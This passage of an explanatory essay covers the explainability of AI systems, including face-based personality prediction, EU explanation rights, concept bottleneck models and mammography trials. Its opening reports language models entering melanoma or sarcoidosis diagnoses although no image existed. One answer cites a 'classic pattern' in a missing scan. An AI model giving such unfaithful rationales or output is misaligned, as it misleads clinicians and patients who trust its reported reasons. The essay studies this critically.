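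In 62 of its 94 melanoma diagnoses for the older white man, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person who read the reasoning would probably have counted these answers as refusals, but a hospital program that read only the diagnosis field would have recorded a suspected cancer. GPT-5.4 did not mention the missing image in its reasoning for any of its 77 diagnoses for the young Black man.

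One of Claude's answers gave sarcoidosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". The mention of demographics may well be faithful, since the description was the only information about the patient, but "classic pattern" refers to a pattern in an image that did not exist.

The models may have learned real differences in how common these diseases are. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black adults in the United States. Vohra points out that the experiment cannot distinguish this from bias in the training data. Either way, a doctor who asks for a reading of a scan wants the evidence in the scan. If the reading only repeated what the patient's age and race suggest, a doctor who already knew them would count that information twice.

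The experiment doesn't show how much the description matters when the model also receives an image. It could matter a lot, since in the test by Restrepo and colleagues GPT-5 mostly followed the text when it contradicted the X-ray. A hospital could check by using the same scan and changing only the patient's stated race, age or sex. For age and sex, it would need scans in which the trait should not affect the diagnosis.

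### Personality and employability from faces

Another test can confirm a disease seen on a medical scan, but it is less clear what a correct answer would be when a system judges someone's personality from a photograph. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to estimate five personality traits from photographs of 96,000 business school graduates, mainly on LinkedIn. The estimates predicted the graduates' school rank, pay and career progress. They were only weakly related to grades and test scores, so they added information beyond those measures. The researchers suggest that employers might find such estimates useful, but warn of discrimination and a loss of individual autonomy.

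The results show that something in the photographs predicts careers, but it need not be personality. Employers also see faces, and if they favour people who look confident or belong to a particular group, a network can predict pay by learning those preferences. An employer who then used the network to choose staff would repeat those preferences and could cite the network's accuracy as justification. Pay can also affect the photograph, because someone with a well-paid job can more easily afford a professional portrait.

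In 2018, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell made a similar point in criticising an earlier study, in which a network had guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. They argued that the network could have relied on make-up, glasses, facial hair and camera angle instead of the shape of the face. People choose these features to present themselves, and their choices differ between social groups and change over time.

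A heat map would do little to settle such a dispute. If it marks the mouth and cheeks, the network might have used a smile, skin tone, make-up or the direction of the light. An employer would probably assume it used the smile, because a link between smiling and friendliness seems plausible. It is also hard to test these features separately by editing the image. Making the light brighter while keeping the expression the same, for example, also makes skin look paler.

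If a person's score changes when only the lighting changes, that is good evidence that the system is not measuring a stable trait. A score that stays the same is much weaker evidence that the system is measuring the intended trait, because the score could depend on the person's sex or ethnic background instead.

### What the law gives the affected person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know why.

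The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result might be sufficient. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

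This right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but it can also cover a score that someone else relies on heavily when making a decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further here, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision.

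Article 86 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The list includes recruitment and credit scoring, so a job applicant rejected after an AI system scored their photograph could qualify. A patient usually could not, because software that reads scans normally counts as high-risk under the separate medical device rules. If a doctor also makes the final decision independently, the patient may have neither right.

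Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. An employer could argue that until then no system legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can use the right in Article 86.

The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Read literally, the exemption could allow a private employer to keep using an old, unchanged recruitment tool without ever owing applicants an explanation under Article 86, though courts might read the provisions differently.

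### Would a plausible but unfaithful explanation be enough?

Under the GDPR, an explanation of the principles "actually applied" has to be faithful, at least in its main points. If a recruitment system rejected someone because of the lighting in their photograph, telling them they had seemed unfriendly would not meet that standard, however clear and convincing it sounded.

The court's suggestion about different data resembles an intervention test. It works well for a credit score, where a company can calculate what would have happened if the applicant had earned 5,000 euros more. For a photograph, someone first has to decide what to vary. A company could mislead an applicant about the decision by truthfully reporting that a broader smile would have raised the score, while leaving out that lighter skin would have raised it more.

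The wording of Article 86 leaves more room for an unfaithful explanation. An employer could describe the system's role by saying that it ranked the applicants and a manager interviewed the top ten. The "main elements of the decision" could be the applicant's low score and the number of places. Both statements would be true without revealing what in the photograph led to the score. A false account of the system's reasons would presumably not count as "meaningful", but the article doesn't require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful.

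An employer might also give an unfaithful explanation unknowingly, because they believed a heat map or written rationale that the supplier's software produced. The applicant normally cannot run the system, and so has no way to discover the mistake. Even someone who could submit new photographs would learn only how the system treats one face, and would need results from many people to show that it treats a group differently.

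Authorities are better able to test a system. The amended Act allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights to obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority. It also allows companies, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as race when needed to detect and correct bias. Without such data, neither a company nor an authority could easily tell whether a system misses more disease in Black patients or gives them lower scores. However, the Act permits but does not require this kind of check for systems outside the high-risk category and for companies that only use a high-risk system.

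## Training for human reasons, and trusting a system without them

If an audit shows that a network relies on a scanner's markings or misses more disease in one group of patients, developers still have to correct the network. One remedy is better training pictures, such as the female doctors and male nurses that researchers added to their classifier's training set. A developer who can't collect such pictures can try to control which evidence the network learns to use.

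### Penalising irrelevant regions

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) marked the parts of training images that should not matter and penalised the network for responding to them. Their loss has three terms:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual loss for classifiers. For image *n* and class *k*, *y* is 1 if *k* is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ* is the probability the network assigns to *k*.

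The second term penalises the network for relying on pixels that people have marked as irrelevant. *A* is 1 if someone has marked pixel *i* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative is the slope of the sum of the log probabilities of all classes as that pixel becomes brighter. Most of the experiments set λ₁ to 1,000. At that value, a marked pixel with a slope of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one with a slope of 0.1 adds 10. The last term keeps the parameters small, a common precaution against memorising the training data.

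Accuracy on held-out images can't guide the choice of λ₁ if those images contain the same shortcut, because a network that uses the shortcut will score best. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. If λ₁ is much larger than that, the network hardly learns the labels and ends up guessing.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A normally trained network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level for ordinary digits. Because the shade was random in the test images, this is good evidence that the network no longer relied on the squares.

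Ross and colleagues also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows what the shortcut is. They train one network, mark the pixels where its slopes are largest, train a second network that has to avoid those pixels, and repeat the process. The second network's accuracy on the digits was back to normal, but some later networks started using the squares again, so an expert still has to examine the networks and choose one.

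The penalty has the same weakness as gradient heat maps, because the slope can be zero in a region that the network relies on, as in the example of the red sign. A mask also can't separate two features in the same place. A mask would work for a letter in the corner of an X-ray, but nobody could mark the signal for race, which networks could detect in almost any part of the image.

### Learning from people's maps and judgements

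Developers can also train a network to rely on the regions that people consider important. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, using human maps of nearly 200,000 pictures from the ClickMe game. They added a term to the loss that grows with the difference between the human map and the network's gradient map at several levels of detail.

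Each network's score is the correlation between its maps and people's, as a percentage of the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. The best of 84 existing networks scored 38%. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% with the new training, and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%.

The rise in the score is weak evidence by itself, because the training directly rewarded the network for producing such maps. A network could learn to have human-like slopes without relying on the same evidence as people. A separate test is more convincing. The researchers covered pictures with noise, except for some of the pixels that people had considered most important, and asked 199 people to decide within about half a second whether each picture showed an animal. As more pixels became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy improved much as people's did, while the original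 transformer needed more of the picture. But the noise also hid the background, so the test can't show whether the retrained network would still use the background if it were visible.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used a different kind of human data in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", until its choices of the odd one out among three objects resembled people's. The teacher then picked the odd one out in new sets of three ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce its choices.

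A new test with 473 people included some sets that mixed very different categories. On these sets, the networks matched the majority's choice 36–57% of the time before the training and 66–69% afterwards. Guessing would give 33%, and a single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The networks also became more robust, with accuracy rising by up to 9.5 percentage points on a collection of photographs that networks often get wrong. They improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when learning new classes from one example each. Some of these gains might come from copying a strong teacher rather than from the human judgements behind it.

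Before the training, one network represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits with the same colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it placed them closer to other animals. The change makes the network's mistakes more sensible, but it doesn't show how the network recognises a lizard. The network could still recognise the lizard by the leaves around it and then group the picture with animals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that human judgement has flaws, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable.

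### Decisions built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model must describe an image in terms chosen by people, then use that description to predict a label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The function *g* turns the image *x* into a score for each concept, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space", and *f* uses only those scores to predict how severe a patient's arthritis is. A radiologist who disagrees about the bone spurs can change that score and see whether the prediction changes.

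The researchers tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts, and on 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts. They trained its two parts either together or separately. In another experiment, each bird species appeared against its own type of background during training, and the researchers shuffled the backgrounds for testing.

| Model | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Bird species wrong | Species wrong after backgrounds changed |
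|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the knee images, but it did reduce it somewhat on the bird images. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with the values that radiologists recorded reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections were simulated, and a tired or hurried doctor would sometimes make the wrong one.

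The bottleneck models did better on new backgrounds but still misclassified nearly half of the birds. The first part of the model is an ordinary network. Naming a concept such as "black wings" doesn't control what evidence that network uses to detect it, so the network can learn to recognise "black wings" from the forest behind the bird.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a model that had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both was always "no". The model should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

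The information leaked because the scores were probabilities. In an invented example, the network might give a 9 a 3% chance of being a 4, because the two look similar, but a 0 only a 0.1% chance. Both scores mean "no", but the second part of the model can learn that 3% tends to go with odd digits. The researchers trained the first part without any information about odd and even, so the leak didn't depend on training the two parts together. Rounding the scores to yes or no prevents this kind of leak, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information.

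Training both parts together makes the problem worse. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave models only one of the ten knee concepts at a time. A predictor that knew the concept's true value had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Models whose parts were trained together had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, so their single score must have contained much more information than the concept. A radiologist who read that score as a measure of bone spurs would misunderstand the prediction. Changing the score might also erase the hidden information, with unpredictable results.

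*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that accurate concepts do not rule out leakage. It proposes checking how well a model can predict the label from the concepts least related to that label, which should be nearly useless for the task. The results of such checks differ greatly between designs. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found no sign of leakage in its own model and strong leakage in an earlier one.

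*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%. Users could still correct its concepts because its training had included examples with the correct concept values filled in. For each species, the five inputs this model weighted most heavily were nearly the same as in the model without leakage.

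This is a strong argument against banning leakage outright, since a model that gets half its answers wrong is of little use. But the 26-point gain came from evidence the model's named concepts don't capture, which could include the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but treats them as a problem for neural networks in general. That doesn't help a doctor much, who would see a list of sensible concepts and have no way to tell how much of the diagnosis depended on them. A developer could at least report how accurate the model is without the unnamed evidence.

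### Agreement scores as a test before deployment

All these training methods treat human reasons as the standard, but people don't always choose the best evidence. In the experiment that cut photographs into segments, the segments chosen by one network often let people recognise an object sooner than those chosen by humans. A developer who penalised the network for using anything outside the kimono would have discouraged it from using the faces that helped people identify the kimono.

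In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan propose evaluating trained networks by their agreement with people. They compare a network's heat map with the region a person would consider relevant, and average the result over a dataset. One version of the score measures how much the map and the region overlap. The other measures how often the brightest point on the map falls inside the region.

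The scores exposed some planted shortcuts. One network was trained on digits with a square whose colour matched the digit, and another on digits with randomly coloured squares. Both read over 98% of digits correctly when the colours matched, but the brightest point was on the digit in only 4.8% of images for the first network, compared with 69.9% for the second. In another test, a network had learned to predict smiles from hair colour, and its brightest point was never on the mouth. The method's main attraction is that the developer didn't need to suspect hair colour in advance.

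A fair network also scored low on the smile test, with its brightest point on the mouth only 26.3% of the time. It often used the cheeks and eyes, which are reasonable evidence of a smile. Three other smile networks had nearly the same accuracy, but one relied mostly on the mouth, one on the nose and one on both. The right choice among them might depend on whether people will be wearing face masks, so a single agreement score isn't enough to choose between them.

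Bang and colleagues then scored 195 ImageNet networks. The overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so any pass mark would have to specify the heat-map method. Vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, partly because their gradient maps are blocky. Networks with higher scores were no better at learning a new set of images from one example per class, although those images were small and simple.

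A low score for agreement between human and network maps is a good reason to investigate, but a high score is not enough to approve a system. The network may use the wrong feature in the right place. Guided Backpropagation outlines the object even when the network's parameters are random, so a network that has learned nothing could still score highly. The score is least informative for a network trained on human maps, because the developer has already optimised what it measures. The same caution applies to driving models trained with reinforcement learning to match their actions to their written reasoning. Such systems still need intervention tests.

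### Explanation or validation

If explanations are this unreliable, people may need another basis for trust. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can understand from the start rather than explain opaque ones afterward. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The review predicts that this requirement would exclude opaque models in nearly all of these cases.

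Under the rule, a company would struggle to justify using the standard network for knee X-rays, because the bottleneck model with separately trained parts was just as accurate. For the birds, the company would have to argue about whether the bottleneck model's 24.0% error rate is "similar" to the standard network's 17.5%. It is also debatable whether any bottleneck model meets Rudin's standard, because people can follow the step from bone spurs to arthritis, but the step from pixels to bone spurs is still opaque.

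Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, draw a different conclusion from the same weaknesses, arguing that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient and that thorough testing, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to make a system safe. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it did.

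The comparison with aspirin is helpful but incomplete, because a tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas the input to a network changes with the scanner, the staff and the patients. The pneumonia network, for example, did worse on X-rays from outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. Validation covers only the conditions that someone has tested, and knowing what evidence a system uses helps people decide which new conditions might matter.

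A model can test well even when it relies on a dangerous reason. Ross and colleagues recount the case of a model for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. It had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the hospital's records because those patients had received better care. Testing on more records from the same hospital would have confirmed the pattern. A doctor who saw the rule could recognise the mistake immediately. A trial might also have revealed it, but only after patients with asthma had received less care.

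These objections are good reasons to want to know a system's reasons, but they don't justify relying on inaccurate explanations of them. Someone who has to choose between a persuasive heat map and a good trial of the system should rely on the trial.

### A trial with 106,000 women

Breast screening is an example of trust based on outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Because the assignment was random, the AI-supported procedure is the most likely reason for the difference, even if nobody can say which features of a mammogram the AI used.

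The trial doesn't establish how much the women benefited. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two groups were the same size, screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Most of the rise in the detection rate therefore came from finding additional cancers rather than from fewer appearing later. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly to cause harm.

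The result applies to the scanners, software, radiologists and women in the trial. If the AI used some peculiarity of the Swedish scanners, the trial would still have found a real benefit, but a hospital with a different scanner might not get it. Results could also be worse for a small group of women without noticeably changing the average over all 106,000. And the trial can't show how the system would perform in a population it hardly included, such as women with a different range of ages or breast densities.

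Repeating a trial of this size for every new scanner or software update would be impractical. A hospital can instead run the system on its own past scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes such a study of 30,724 screening examinations in Norway. If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, they would have had about 70% fewer scans to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. But nobody acted on the AI's ratings in this study, so it can't show how radiologists would change their behaviour if they knew that the AI had selected the scans.

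After a hospital starts using the system, it can monitor results by scanner and by patient group, but missed cancers may not become apparent for months or years. Checking which evidence the system uses is quicker. For example, before using the new scanner on patients, the hospital could test whether the system's ratings change when someone alters the contrast or covers the labels on a scan.

### What each purpose requires

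A developer looking for faults can work with imperfect explanations, because a heat map or an agreement score only has to help the developer choose what to test next. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often keep explanations in-house for troubleshooting and don't show them to users.

A doctor deciding about a single patient mainly needs to know how often the system is right for similar patients on the same type of scanner. An explanation can help if it points to something the doctor can verify, such as a bone spur. A convincing rationale can't replace this evidence, because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice that came with one. If the system lets the doctor correct a concept, its developer should have shown that such corrections improve the diagnosis.

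Average performance doesn't help an accident investigator much. A car can have an excellent safety record and still have failed to brake because of a shadow. The investigator needs a faithful account of one past decision, and the best way to get one is to rerun the car's software on its saved inputs.

Someone appealing against a decision needs to know the actual grounds for it, in terms they can dispute. Named concepts suit this well, because an applicant can show that the system recorded one incorrectly, and the organisation can rerun the decision with the correct value. If the outcome stays the same, the reviewer should check whether unnamed information is leaking through the concepts before telling the applicant that the mistake made no difference.
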